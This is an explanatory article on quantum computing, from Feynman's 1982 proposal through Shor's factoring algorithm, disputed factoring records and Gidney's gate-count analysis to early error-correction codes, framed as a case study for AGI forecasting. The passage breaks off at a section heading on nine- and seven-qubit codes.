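# Quantum computing from Feynman's 1982 proposal to error-corrected machines, and what its record says about forecasting AGI

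## What is a quantum computer, and what did Feynman propose?

A quantum computer stores information in the quantum states of physical systems, such as single atoms or superconducting circuits, and computes by changing those states in a controlled way. It should need far fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary ("classical") computer for a few kinds of problem, such as simulating molecules and factoring large numbers, but it would help little or not at all with most problems. Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, compare its likely role to that of a graphics chip, a specialised unit that a classical computer uses for certain jobs.

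The idea of a quantum computer dates from the early 1980s, and the American physicist Richard Feynman gave its best-known version in a May 1981 talk, published as *Simulating Physics with Computers* (1982). In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum method for factoring that would break much of the encryption used on the internet, and governments and companies have since put billions into the hardware. Working machines exist, but nobody has built one large and reliable enough to break real encryption. Because the project is decades old and much of its promise is still unfulfilled, it is a natural comparison for people forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. How good the comparison is depends on which goal the project is judged against, and its founders already differed on what the goal was.

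### Qubits, gates and interference

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, has a number called an amplitude attached to each possibility. Physicists write its state as

a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, with |a|² + |b|² = 1.

Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |a|² or 1 with probability |b|², and destroys the original amplitudes. These probabilities alone could describe a biased coin. A qubit differs because amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can be negative (in general they are complex numbers). Two contributions to the same outcome can therefore cancel or reinforce each other, which is called interference.

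A gate is an operation that changes the amplitudes of one or a few qubits. The Hadamard gate turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. If it is applied once to a qubit in state |0⟩, a measurement gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it is applied twice, with no measurement in between, the result is always 0, whereas a fair coin flipped twice is still random. This happens because the two contributions to the amplitude of 0 are ½ and ½, which add to 1, while those to the amplitude of 1 are ½ and −½, which cancel.

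Two qubits need four amplitudes, one each for 00, 01, 10 and 11. Preskill (2021), in *Quantum computing 40 years later*, gives the standard example. Start with both qubits at 0 and apply a Hadamard gate to the first. Then apply a controlled-NOT gate, which flips the second qubit only if the first is 1. The result is

(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2.

Measuring either qubit gives a random result, but the two results always match. The qubits are now entangled, which means that neither has a definite state of its own, even when the state of the pair is fully known. A short, fixed list of one- and two-qubit gates is enough to approximate any operation on any number of qubits, though the two-qubit gates are harder to build.

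Applying a Hadamard gate to each of n qubits lets a machine hold all 2ⁿ possible inputs together, and one run of a program then attaches the right output to each. But reading the qubits at that point gives only one random input and its output, which could be had without the machine by picking an input at random. Popular accounts often overlook this and conclude that a quantum computer tries all the answers at once. In Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this the fundamental misstep. A useful algorithm has to arrange the amplitudes so that contributions to wrong answers cancel and contributions to the right one add up, without knowing the right answer beforehand. That takes special structure in the problem. For search without such structure, a quantum computer reduces the number of steps to roughly the square root,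 so a million steps become about a thousand.

Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, gave an early example of a quantum speedup and its limits. He took a function f that accepts 0 or 1 and returns 0 or 1. One quantum run produces the state (|0, f(0)⟩ + |1, f(1)⟩)/√2. Reading this state directly gives one of the two values, but Deutsch described a different measurement that reveals only whether the two values are equal. The amplitudes for the wrong answer cancel, so a single run gives the correct answer half the time. Otherwise, the measurement returns "fail" and the information is lost. Deutsch imagined a stock-market forecast that takes two days to compute classically. A quantum computer would deliver it in one day, but only on half of all days, so it would be no faster on average. In the early 1990s, others found quantum algorithms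 with much larger speedups.

### Why fifty particles are too many

Each added qubit doubles the number of amplitudes. Ten qubits need 1,024 amplitudes, and fifty need 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 quadrillion. At 16 bytes per amplitude, a classical computer would need about 18 petabytes (18 million gigabytes) to store the state of fifty qubits at one instant. At 300 qubits the count is about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. In 2021 Preskill put the limit of brute-force simulation at roughly fifty qubits.

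The figure is for the worst case. Qubits that are not entangled need only two numbers each, and many entangled states have structure that a classical program can exploit. Researchers have looked for a shortcut for the hard cases and not found one, but nobody has proved that none exists. A classical computer with unlimited time and memory could compute anything a quantum computer can, so the two differ only in efficiency.

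Feynman required that the size of a computer simulating physics grow only in proportion to the region of space and time it simulates. Quantum mechanics describes R particles by an amplitude for every possible arrangement of them. With N points in space there are Nᴿ arrangements, so a computer that stores an amplitude for each one grows too fast to meet this requirement.

Feynman saw that this argument was incomplete, because ordinary probability has the same problem. Listing the chance of every arrangement of R drifting dust grains also takes Nᴿ numbers. A programmer can avoid making that list by having the computer roll dice to imitate one possible history, then repeating the process. To see whether dice could also imitate quantum physics, Feynman rewrote the quantum equations to resemble those of a dice-rolling machine as closely as possible. He found that some of the "probabilities" had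 to be negative. In one of his examples, the four values are 0.6, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.2.

He then showed that the problem was not just an artefact of his notation. In his example, an atom emits two photons towards two polarisation detectors. When the detectors are at the same angle, the photons always give the same result. If each photon carries instructions that fix its result at every angle, the two sets of instructions must match, and the results can agree at most two-thirds of the time when the detectors are 30 degrees apart. Quantum theory predicts three-quarters, and experiments confirm it. This is a version of a theorem by the physicist John Bell, whom Feynman did not mention. The theorem rules out only dice-rolling machines in which each part responds just to its own surroundings. A classical computer that stores every amplitude can reproduce the three-quarters figure, but the resources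 it needs grow exponentially with the number of particles.

### Four proposals

Feynman's solution was to build the computer itself out of quantum parts. Benioff (1980) had already brought quantum mechanics and computing together in *The computer as a physical system*, which described a quantum-mechanical model of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer. He wanted to know whether an isolated system that obeys quantum laws and loses no energy could compute at all. His model, which did not address speed, indicated that it could. Deutsch later called the model "effectively classical" because an ordinary Turing machine can reproduce everything it does.

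The mathematician Yuri Manin came closer to Feynman's point in a 1980 book in Russian. He translated the relevant passage in *Classical computing, quantum computing, and Shor's factoring algorithm* (1999). Manin was thinking about how DNA copies itself, and suggested that biology might need a theory of "quantum automata". He noted that the space of quantum states grows exponentially, and quoted an estimate that modelling a single methane molecule would take 10⁴² grid points. He asked for an abstract theory of these automata and deliberately left out how to build them.

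Feynman sketched a device he called a "universal quantum simulator". It is a lattice of two-state elements, each interacting with its neighbours, that an experimenter sets up to obey the same laws as the system under study. He introduced this part of the talk as something "you might call a side-remark" and spent more time on the failure of classical machines. He was fairly sure the lattice could imitate bosons, one of the two families of particles, but unsure about fermions, the family that includes electrons. He left others to work out which quantum systems can simulate which. Seth Lloyd proved Feynman's conjecture about efficient simulation in 1996, according to the historical review *From Quantum Mechanics to Quantum Software Engineering* (2024).

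Deutsch started instead from the claim, due to Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, that one universal machine can compute whatever is computable. He restated it as a law of physics: a universal computer should be able to simulate any finite physical system perfectly. Classical machines cannot do this, so he defined a quantum machine whose laws of motion stay fixed and which the user programs only by choosing its starting state, much as one loads software into a laptop without rewiring it. Deutsch did not count Feynman's simulator as a computer in this sense, because programming it meant giving it new laws of motion, and Feynman had not explained how to do that. Deutsch's machine would also run tasks that have nothing to do with physics, which raised the question of whether it might do some of those faster than a classical machine.

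The field therefore started with two targets, a simulator of physics and a universal programmable machine, and progress on them has differed. Laboratories have built "analog" simulators, collections of atoms arranged to behave like some material of interest, for more than twenty years. *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (Preskill, 2025) lists such devices with thousands of lattice sites. They are recognisably what Feynman described, though each can imitate only a narrow range of systems, and only approximately. Deutsch's universal machine requires far more control, and Shor's codebreaking, which became a third target in 1994, needs a large machine of that kind. The field's starting date is also debatable. *Assessing the Benefits and Risks of Quantum Computers* (Scholten, Williams and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the idea could be traced to a lecture Feynman gave in 1959.

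### Decoherence and gate errors

Amplitudes last only as long as no information about the qubits leaks out of the machine. A stray electric field or a warm object nearby can act as an unintended measurement and turn a qubit into an ordinary bit. Physicists call this decoherence, and the time a qubit lasts before it happens is called the coherence time. Builders have to shield the qubits from their surroundings while still letting in the lasers or microwaves that drive the gates, and they must also make the qubits interact strongly with one another on command.

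Gates also fail on their own. The usual measure is the gate error rate, the chance that one basic operation fails, which is generally given for two-qubit gates because those fail most often. Small error rates compound quickly. At one error per thousand gates, a computation of 1,000 gates finishes without an error about 37% of the time, and one of 5,000 gates less than 1% of the time. In a 2019 demonstration, Google's 53-qubit Sycamore chip had an error rate a little under 1% and gave a correct output about once in 500 runs, so the team repeated the computation millions of times to get a usable signal.

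Preskill estimates that the machines of late 2025 could perform thousands of two-qubit operations, and that the broad range of scientific and commercial uses people hope for would take billions or trillions. Better hardware alone is unlikely to close that gap. The accepted solution is to spread each qubit of the computation, called a logical qubit, over many hardware units, called physical qubits, so that the machine can find and repair errors as it runs.

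### The machines

Preskill's 2025 talk also gives figures for the leading machines, converted here from success rates to error rates.

| Hardware | What serves as the qubit | Machine | Physical qubits | Two-qubit gate error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapped ions | A charged atom in an electric trap | Quantinuum Helios | 98 | 0.08% |
| Superconducting circuits | A tiny circuit near absolute zero | IBM Heron | 156 | 0.12% |
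| Superconducting circuits | The same | Google Willow | 105 | 0.12% |
| Neutral atoms | An uncharged atom in a focused laser beam | Harvard, QuEra and MIT | 448 | 0.46% |

Ions of one kind are all identical, some keep their state for longer than a second, and any two in a trap can share a gate. *Why this 98-qubit quantum computer is a big deal* (Vicinanza, 2026) describes one such machine, Helios, which suspends 98 atoms in a laboratory in Broomfield, Colorado. Ion gates are slow, however, taking tens of microseconds or more. Superconducting gates take tens of nanoseconds, about a thousand times less, and many can run in parallel. But no two superconducting circuits are exactly alike, engineers have to recalibrate them often, and a qubit can usually interact only with its neighbours on the chip. Neutral atoms are the easiest to gather in large numbers, and laboratories already hold thousands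 in laser arrays. They are also slow, and atoms escape and need replacing. Photons, a fourth option, travel well and barely interact with their surroundings, but they also barely interact with each other, which makes two-qubit gates difficult. As of August 2026, no one knew which technology would win, according to Quanta Magazine's *Building a Quantum Computer, One Fragile Qubit at a Time* (2026).

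A qubit count means little unless you know what type of machine it describes. A quantum annealer, the type D-Wave is known for, works by letting its qubits settle towards their lowest-energy arrangement rather than by running a sequence of gates. Its operators first encode a problem, usually finding the best of many combinations, in the forces between the qubits, so that the lowest-energy arrangement represents the answer. Annealers reached thousands of qubits years before any gate-based machine had hundreds. They lack a practical scheme for error correction, so Sevilla and Riedel left them out of their forecast of large-scale quantum computing.

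Gate machines without full error correction are called NISQ, for "noisy intermediate-scale quantum". Noise limits how long they can compute, whatever their size. A fault-tolerant machine computes on logical qubits and corrects errors faster than they spread, so in principle it can run for as long as the problem requires. Sevilla and Riedel marked fault-tolerant machines "theoretical" in their 2020 table of milestones, but that label is out of date. Ur Rehman (2026) writes in *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* that in December 2026 Quantinuum reported a universal fault-tolerant computation on Helios, a machine with 98 physical qubits.

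## What does Shor's algorithm do, and why has it factored only tiny numbers?

RSA is an encryption method from 1977 that still protects much of the traffic on the internet. A user picks two large primes, p and q, keeps them secret, and publishes their product N along with another number, e. To encrypt a message m, a sender raises it to the power e and keeps only the remainder after dividing by N (written mᵉ mod N). The user recovers m by raising the result to a secret power d and again keeping only the remainder. For example, if p = 3, q = 11, e = 3 and d = 7, then N = 33. The message 4 becomes 4³ mod 33 = 31, and decrypting it gives 31⁷ mod 33 = 4. The user can compute d quickly from p and q, but finding it from N and e alone is as hard as factoring N. Factoring 33 is trivial, but in the RSA-2048 standard N has up to 617 decimal digits (Farkas, 2026, *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major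 Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days*).

Most of Shor's 1994 method for factoring such numbers is ordinary arithmetic that a laptop can do, and only one step needs quantum hardware.

### From factors to a period

When successive powers of 7 are divided by 15, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13, 1, and so on. The sequence repeats every four steps, so its period, r, is 4. In general, the period of a number a modulo N is the smallest positive r for which aʳ mod N = 1.

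Some school algebra leads from the period to the factors. If aʳ leaves a remainder of 1, then N divides aʳ − 1. When r is even, this can be split in two:

aʳ − 1 = (a^(r/2) − 1)(a^(r/2) + 1).

Unless one of the two brackets is a multiple of N, p divides one and q divides the other. Euclid's algorithm, a fast method for finding the greatest common divisor (gcd) of two numbers, then extracts p and q. With a = 7 and r = 4, a^(r/2) is 49, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 15. The brackets become 3 and 5, the factors of 15.

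*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) sketches the procedure, which in full runs:

1. Pick a random a between 1 and N and compute gcd(a, N). If the result is greater than 1, it is already a factor.
2. Otherwise, find the period r of a.
3. If r is odd, or if a^(r/2) leaves the remainder N − 1, go back and pick another a.
4. If not, compute gcd(a^(r/2) − 1, N) and gcd(a^(r/2) + 1, N). Both are factors.

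For N = 21 and a = 2, the remainders are 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and 1, so the period is 6. Half of 6 is 3, and 2³ = 8. Then gcd(8 − 1, 21) = 7 and gcd(8 + 1, 21) = 3, which are the factors of 21. Some other choices of a fail. For a = 4, the remainders are 4, 16 and 1, so the period is 3, which is odd. For a = 5, the period is 6, but 5³ = 125 leaves a remainder of 20, which is N − 1. When N is the product of two different odd primes, at least half of the choices of a that share no factor with N succeed, so a few attempts are normally enough.

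The only hard part is finding the period. A person can find it for 21 by listing powers, but *The true cost of factoring* (2026) points out that short periods are rare for large numbers and that most periods are comparable in size to N itself. For RSA-2048, listing the powers would take more than 10⁶⁰⁰ steps.

### How a quantum computer finds the period

The machine uses two groups of qubits, called registers. One holds an exponent x and the other holds aˣ mod N. For N = 15 and a = 7, four qubits are enough for the exponent, which can then take any value from 0 to 15. A Hadamard gate on each of the four gives every exponent the same amplitude, and a sequence of multiplications fills in the second register:

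¼ (|0⟩|1⟩ + |1⟩|7⟩ + |2⟩|4⟩ + |3⟩|13⟩ + |4⟩|1⟩ + … + |15⟩|13⟩).

Reading both registers now would give only one random exponent and its remainder. Suppose instead that the operator reads only the second register and gets 4. The exponents that lead to 4 are 2, 6, 10 and 14, so the first register is left in the state

½ (|2⟩ + |6⟩ + |10⟩ + |14⟩).

The gaps between these exponents equal the period. The operator still can't see these gaps, because a reading returns only one of the four exponents, and another run will probably produce a different remainder and set of exponents.

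The quantum Fourier transform solves this by interference. It gives each possible reading k an amplitude that is the sum of one contribution from every exponent x in the register. One can picture each contribution as an arrow turned through x·k/16 of a full circle. For k = 4, the arrows from 2, 6, 10 and 14 have made 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 turns, so they all point the same way and add up. For k = 1, each arrow is a quarter-turn ahead of the one before, so the four cancel. Only the readings 0, 4, 8 and 12 can occur, and they are equally likely. If the exponents were 3, 7, 11 and 15 instead, all the arrows for a given k would rotate by the same amount, leaving these chances unchanged.

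Each surviving reading, divided by 16, equals a whole number divided by the period. Readings of 4 and 12 give 1/4 and 3/4, whose denominator is the period, 4. A reading of 8 gives 2/4, which reduces to 1/2 and suggests a period of 2, but 7² leaves a remainder of 4 instead of 1, so 2 is ruled out. A reading of 0 gives no information about the period. Half of the runs therefore succeed, and the operator repeats the others.

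This example is unusually simple because 4 divides 16 exactly. For N = 21 and a = 2, the period is 6, which divides no power of two, so the cancellation is incomplete. With nine qubits for the exponent, the likely readings cluster near multiples of 512/6, or about 85.3. A reading of 85 gives 85/512. The method of continued fractions, which finds simple fractions close to a given number, then returns 1/6. To make this reliable for any N, the exponent register needs a little over twice as many qubits as N has binary digits, as *Coherence and entanglement dynamics in Shor's algorithm* (2026) sets out.

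### The speedup, and who wanted it

The machine can fill the second register much faster than by listing the powers. The programmer computes a, a², a⁴, a⁸ and so on in advance by repeated squaring, and the binary digits of x determine which of these numbers the machine multiplies together. For an N with n binary digits, that takes about 2n multiplications, each conditional on one qubit. With the schoolbook method, each multiplication needs around n² gates, so the total grows roughly as n³, and doubling the length of N makes the job about eight times longer. RSA-2048 needs about 4,096 multiplications and billions of gates.

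The best published method for ordinary computers, the general number field sieve, takes a number of steps that grows roughly as

exp(1.92 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

For a 2,048-digit binary number this comes to about 10³⁵. Going from 1,024 binary digits to 2,048 multiplies the work by about a billion, compared with eight for Shor's method. Nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't do better. In November 2026 there were rumours that an AI company had found a polynomial-time method, meaning one where the work grows only as a fixed power of n. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation.

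Shor's approach also solves the related discrete logarithm problem, so it breaks Diffie–Hellman key exchange and elliptic-curve encryption as well as RSA. Together these made up most of the public-key encryption in use. Simulating physics had appealed mainly to physicists, but codebreaking interested governments, and by the later 1990s the US National Security Agency was paying for quantum computing research. Work on hardware also moved quickly. In 1995 Ignacio Cirac and Peter Zoller proposed a way to build gates from trapped ions, and a group at the US standards institute NIST demonstrated a two-qubit gate the same year.

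Factoring also gave the field a measure of progress that outsiders could follow. Anyone can check that 3 × 5 = 15, and a machine that factors a larger number looks better.

### A record that nobody agrees on

In 2001 a group at IBM factored 15 with a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) machine, which uses atomic nuclei in the molecules of a liquid as qubits. Each nucleus behaves like a tiny bar magnet that can point up or down. The experiment needed seven such nuclei in one molecule. According to IBM, two of its chemists helped design and make a new molecule for the purpose, a "perfluorobutadienyl iron complex". Researchers do not expect liquid NMR to scale to large problems, and some have questioned whether these machines were properly quantum.

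*Practical Challenges in Executing Shor's Algorithm on Existing Quantum Platforms* (2025) traces the experiments that followed. Groups using photons factored 15 again, and a photonic experiment reported factoring 21 in 2012. A trapped-ion experiment factored 15 in 2016, and another experiment attempted 35 in 2019. In August 2026 a new superconducting device was still factoring 15, although *Demonstrating advantages of dynamic quantum circuits on a hybrid superconducting qubit-cavity processor* (2026) reports success with all six values of a that can work.

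Even the current record is disputed. The security writer Bruce Schneier, summarising a paper by Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus in *Cheating on Quantum Computing Benchmarks* (2025), gives it as 35. But the paper itself, *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer* (2025), lists 35 as a failed attempt and 21 as the largest success. The computer scientist Ben Recht puts the record at 15. In one sentence of a footnote in *Cryptopocalypse* (2026), he dismisses an unnamed group's 2026 claim to have factored 21 because, he says, they prepared the circuit knowing that 21 = 3 × 7. Recht doubts that anyone will ever build a useful quantum computer, but his objection is a standard one and applies to most of the earlier results too.

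### Circuits built from the answer

The multiplications take far more computation than any other part of the algorithm, so experimenters simplify them into what they call a "compiled" circuit. Some simplification is harmless, but a designer who already knows the factors can remove nearly everything. In *Oversimplifying Quantum Factoring* (2013), John Smolin, Graeme Smith and Alexander Vargo showed how much such a designer can remove.

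Smolin, Smith and Vargo choose an a whose period is 2. For N = 21, a = 13 works, because 13² = 169 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 21. The factors are then gcd(13 − 1, 21) = 3 and gcd(13 + 1, 21) = 7. With such a short period, the whole quantum computation fits on two qubits, and its output is a random choice between two readings, one of which gives the factors, so a coin toss would work just as well. The method handles any product of two different odd primes, and the researchers applied it to a 768-bit number. For an RSA number, however, only two values of a have a period of 2 and lead to the factors, and a designer who has one of them can find the factors with Euclid's algorithm, without a quantum computer. Smolin, Smith and Vargo objected even to the word "compiled", since it is "not legitimate for a compiler to know the answer". They argued that the length of the period measures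 the difficulty of a demonstration better than the size of the number.

According to Gutmann and Neuhaus, compiling cut the qubits needed to factor 15 from eight to two, and those needed to factor 21 from ten to two. The practice continues on newer hardware. The company Infleqtion recently ran what Quantum Computing Report's *Infleqtion unveils new architecture to achieve 1000 logical qubits by 2030* calls a "pre-compiled variant" of Shor's algorithm on logical qubits. Such shortcuts can be reasonable when they are openly labelled. *From Period Finding to Lattice Sampling* (2026) used special circuits for 15 because it studied how noise affects the Fourier step, and general arithmetic would have obscured that effect.

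The much larger numbers in the headlines rely on a different kind of shortcut, a hidden weakness in the number itself. One group reported factoring 143 in 2012. Its factors, 11 and 13, are only 2 apart, so adding 1 to 143 and taking the square root gives 12, the number midway between them. In 2024, researchers using a D-Wave annealer claimed to have factored 2,048-bit RSA numbers. Gutmann and Neuhaus found that the primes in these numbers were either 2 or 6 apart, which no real RSA software would allow. They wrote a square-root program for the VIC-20, a home computer from 1981, and ran it on an emulator. On the original machine, it would have factored each of the ten numbers in about 16.5 seconds.

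Gutmann and Neuhaus matched the smaller quantum factoring records using an abacus, which divided 15 and 21 by 3, and a dog named Scribble, whose three barks gave a factor of both numbers. These demonstrations were jokes, but they support a serious finding. Gutmann and Neuhaus could not identify any quantum factoring that avoided both specially chosen numbers and heavy preparation on an ordinary computer. They also note that the papers on 15, 21 and 35 never claimed to set records, and that the media added that claim later.

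### Why 21 costs a hundred times more than 15

Craig Gidney, a Google researcher who designs quantum algorithms and error-correction schemes, agrees that the claims to have factored 21 don't count, because the circuits skip the multiplications, but he draws a different conclusion about the field. In *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?*, Gidney (2025) compared the number of two-qubit gates in the 2001 circuit for 15 with the number in a circuit for 21 that does perform the multiplications. When he asks people to guess the difference, they tend to say that the circuit for 21 needs 25% more gates, or perhaps twice as many.

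| | N = 15 | N = 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications in the general method | 8 | 10 |
| Multiplications by a number other than 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Remaining after a cheap first one | 1 | 9 |
| Cost of each remaining one | 2 conditional swaps | 41 Toffoli gates |
| Total two-qubit gates | 21 | 2,405 |

A Toffoli gate flips one qubit only if two others are both 1, and it takes six two-qubit gates to build. (Gidney's own breakdown for 15 adds up to 18 gates, not 21, which makes the gap slightly larger.)

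With a = 2, the multipliers for factoring 15 are 2, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and multiplying by 1 takes no gates. For 21 they are 2, 4, 16, 4, 16 and so on, none of which is 1. The first multiplication takes very few gates in both cases because it always starts from 1, which saves half of the remaining work for 15 but only a tenth for 21.

The last simplification is possible because 15 is one less than a power of two. Doubling a number mod 15 rotates its four binary digits. For example, 7 is 0111, doubling it gives 14, or 1110, and doubling again gives 13, or 1101. Multiplying by 4 therefore only requires swapping digits. Nothing similar works for 21, and the best circuit Gidney knows for multiplying by 4 mod 21 uses 41 Toffoli gates. Colleagues helped him find it by running computationally intensive searches, and he thinks that with a more typical level of optimisation, the circuit for factoring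 21 would be about 500 times as large as the one for 15.

For both numbers, computing the same table to prepare the circuit already reveals the period, even without using the known factors. The multipliers for 15 become 1 after two squarings, so the period divides 4. The 2026 superconducting experiment used this property to leave out one round of its circuit. For 21, the multipliers 4 and 16 repeat, which shows that 2² and 2⁸ leave the same remainder, so 2⁶ must leave a remainder of 1. The preparation stops revealing the period only for much larger numbers.

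The number of gates Shor's algorithm needs grows roughly as the cube of the length of the number being factored. The jump from 15 to 21 is so large because 15 is an exceptionally easy case. Hackaday's *Why Haven't Quantum Computers Factored 21 Yet?* (2026) misreads Gidney's post as showing that the number of gates grows exponentially, in which case the algorithm would be of little use.

### Should the record have stayed flat?

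Gidney's figures imply that the factoring record should hardly move until error correction works. The prediction of little movement before then holds up well. *The predictable failure of the QDay Prize* (2026) puts gate error rates at around 10% in 1996 and around 0.1% now, a hundredfold improvement. At 10%, the 21-gate circuit for factoring 15 runs without an error about 11% of the time. At 0.1%, the 2,405-gate circuit for factoring 21 does so about 9% of the time. Thirty years of better gates therefore moved the record only one step, from 15 to 21.

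By the same arithmetic, an honest run of the circuit for 21 would now succeed 9% of the time, which is tolerable because the output is easy to check. Real hardware would do worse than this estimate, because qubits also decay while they wait and a machine has to translate each gate into operations it can perform. *Neural Guided Sampling for Quantum Circuit Optimization* (2025) translated Gidney's circuit directly for an ion trap, got 16,180 gates, and called it infeasible on current machines. Error correction would solve this, but Gidney suggests that it could multiply the number of qubits by a hundred, so that factoring 21 would take ten thousand times the resources of factoring 15. IBM (2026) reported an error-correction demonstration with 2,415 two-qubit operations, almost exactly Gidney's count, on 70 logical qubits. But it included only 468 T gates, which are especially hard to protect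 from errors, and the 369 Toffoli gates in Gidney's circuit would need about 1,500 of them by standard methods.

A successful run would also prove little, because small cases of Shor's algorithm often succeed by luck. Of the 19 numbers from 2 to 20, eight share a factor with 21, so step 1 of the procedure factors 21 without any quantum hardware 42% of the time. In an April Fools' paper in 2025, Gidney "factored" every number up to 255 on a quantum computer and showed that a random number generator did it just as quickly. A year later, the QDay Prize, which offered one bitcoin (then worth about $77,000) for the largest problem solved with Shor's algorithm, went to an entry that broke a 15-bit elliptic-curve key. The programmer Yuval Adam then replaced the quantum computer's outputs with random ones, and the results were indistinguishable. Gidney had warned the organisers of this problem when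 he declined to enter, and they have since accepted the criticism.

The prediction that the record will then rise fast is harder to test, though part of it is arithmetic. If the computation required grows as the cube of the number's length, a hundredfold improvement like the one needed to go from 15 to 21 would next take a machine from 21 to numbers in the millions. A second would reach about 32 decimal digits, a third about 150, and a fourth RSA-2048. These figures are rough, and since Gidney's circuit for 21 is unusually well optimised, the first step would probably require more than a hundredfold improvement. Even so, a simple extrapolation from past records will miss such rapid growth. Cook (2025) tried one as an exercise in *Extrapolating quantum factoring*. Going from 15 to 21 in about ten years is a gain of half a binary digit per decade, which puts 1,024-bit RSA keys some 20,000 years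 away.

But the arithmetic doesn't show how long each hundredfold improvement will take. The last one took thirty years. At that pace the remaining four would take until the middle of the next century, and the record would rise slowly. It will rise quickly only if error correction makes the next improvements much easier than the last, by using extra qubits to lower error rates. Aaronson expects "smooth sailing" to larger numbers after a first fault-tolerant factoring of 15, but adds in *Quantum Investment Bros* that he doesn't know how fast it will go. Gidney pointed out a possible obstacle in a comment on Aaronson's *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”*. A new kind of fault that strikes once in a million rounds would be hard to notice in an experiment that already has an error about once in a thousand, but long computations would encounter it.

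A sceptic can accept all of Gidney's gate counts and still object that the factoring record isn't evidence of progress. If the record would be 15 or 21 whether or not the machines were improving, it can't show that progress has stopped or that there has been any. Gidney's account and Recht's belief that the machines will never work both predict a flat record up to now. The flat record does rule out anyone having publicly run a large error-corrected machine ten years ago, because much larger numbers would have been factored by now. But it provides almost no evidence about whether such a machine is five years away or fifty.

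Progress therefore has to be measured in other ways, and the people proposing the measures often sell the machines. Quantinuum's *Scaling the Signal* (July 2026) presented a large quantum Fourier transform, run on 98 physical qubits, as a more grounded way to assess progress. The Fourier transform is essential to Shor's algorithm, but Gidney says it takes negligible computation compared with the multiplications, so a machine could do well on this test and still be far from factoring anything. He recommends watching whether logical qubits become more reliable as they get larger. This is a better test for an outsider because it can fail. If the sceptics are right about noise, making the codes larger will at some point stop improving reliability.

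Factoring could become a fair test of quantum computers again once the numbers are large enough. Gutmann and Neuhaus propose criteria for choosing numbers without hidden weaknesses. Gidney's complaint about the QDay Prize suggests that experimenters should also replace the quantum computer with a random number generator and show that the method then fails.

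## How can a quantum computer correct its own errors?

An ordinary computer can protect a bit by keeping three copies and taking a majority vote. In the mid-1990s several physicists doubted that anything similar could work for qubits. Rolf Landauer of IBM compared quantum computers to analog machines. A digital circuit restores every signal to 0 or 1, but a qubit's amplitudes vary continuously, so small inaccuracies would add up. William Unruh calculated in 1995 that contact with the surroundings would severely limit how long a quantum computation could last. Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond, who ran experiments on single atoms and photons, took a mostly pessimistic view in their 1996 article "Quantum computing: dream or nightmare?"

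In 1995 Shor found a code that corrects errors by spreading one qubit over nine, and Andrew Steane soon found one that needs only seven. Many researchers had at first thought correction was impossible, according to Quanta Magazine's *Quantum Computers Cross Critical Error Threshold*. Majority voting seems hopeless because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring copies to compare them would destroy the amplitudes. It is also unclear how a vote could correct an error that turns a qubit by a hundredth of a flip. Shor's code gets around all of these problems, and three qubits are enough to show the idea.

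### The three-qubit code

Suppose a machine copies 0 as 00 and 1 as 11. Quantum gates act on each term of a superposition separately, so the same machine turns a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ into a|00⟩ + b|11⟩. Two true copies would be (a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩), which also contains |01⟩ and |10⟩. This is the no-cloning theorem in miniature. The failed copy is useful all the same, because it spreads a and b over two qubits without revealing them. A third qubit gives

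a|000⟩ + b|111⟩.

If a stray field flips the second qubit, the state becomes a|010⟩ + b|101⟩. To find the flip, the operator checks whether neighbouring qubits agree, without reading either one. The check uses a helper qubit (an "ancilla") that starts at 0. One controlled-NOT gate flips the helper if qubit 1 is 1, and another flips it if qubit 2 is 1. Two flips cancel, so the helper ends at 0 if the qubits agree and at 1 if they differ. Qubits 1 and 2 differ in both terms of the damaged state, so reading the helper is certain to give 1 and reveals nothing about a or b.

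| Qubit that flipped | Qubits 1 and 2 | Qubits 2 and 3 | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agree | Agree | None |
| 1 | Differ | Agree | Flip qubit 1 |
| 2 | Differ | Differ | Flip qubit 2 |
| 3 | Agree | Differ | Flip qubit 3 |

The same checks deal with partial flips. Suppose the field only nudges qubit 2, so that the damaged state enters with a small amplitude ε:

√(1 − ε²) (a|000⟩ + b|111⟩) + ε (a|010⟩ + b|101⟩).

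(The exact expression has a factor of −i in front of ε, which doesn't affect the results here.) With ε = 0.1, measuring the helpers gives "agree, agree" 99% of the time and returns the qubits to their original state. The other 1% of the time, it gives "differ, differ" and turns the nudge into a complete flip, which the operator reverses. Measurement therefore turns a continuous error into either no error or a complete flip, which answers Landauer's objection. The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov works through this example in his sceptical 2006 article, *Is Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation Really Possible?*, and grants that it contains "a remarkable 'quantum trick'".

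The code fails if two qubits flip, because the checks then point to the third, and flipping that one leaves all three wrong. If each qubit flips independently with probability 1%, two or more flip about 0.03% of the time, so the code fails about one-thirtieth as often as a single unprotected qubit. But if two qubits flip together 1% of the time, the code fails as often as the single qubit. Much of the argument about whether quantum computers can work is about whether errors are independent or correlated.

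### Nine qubits, then seven

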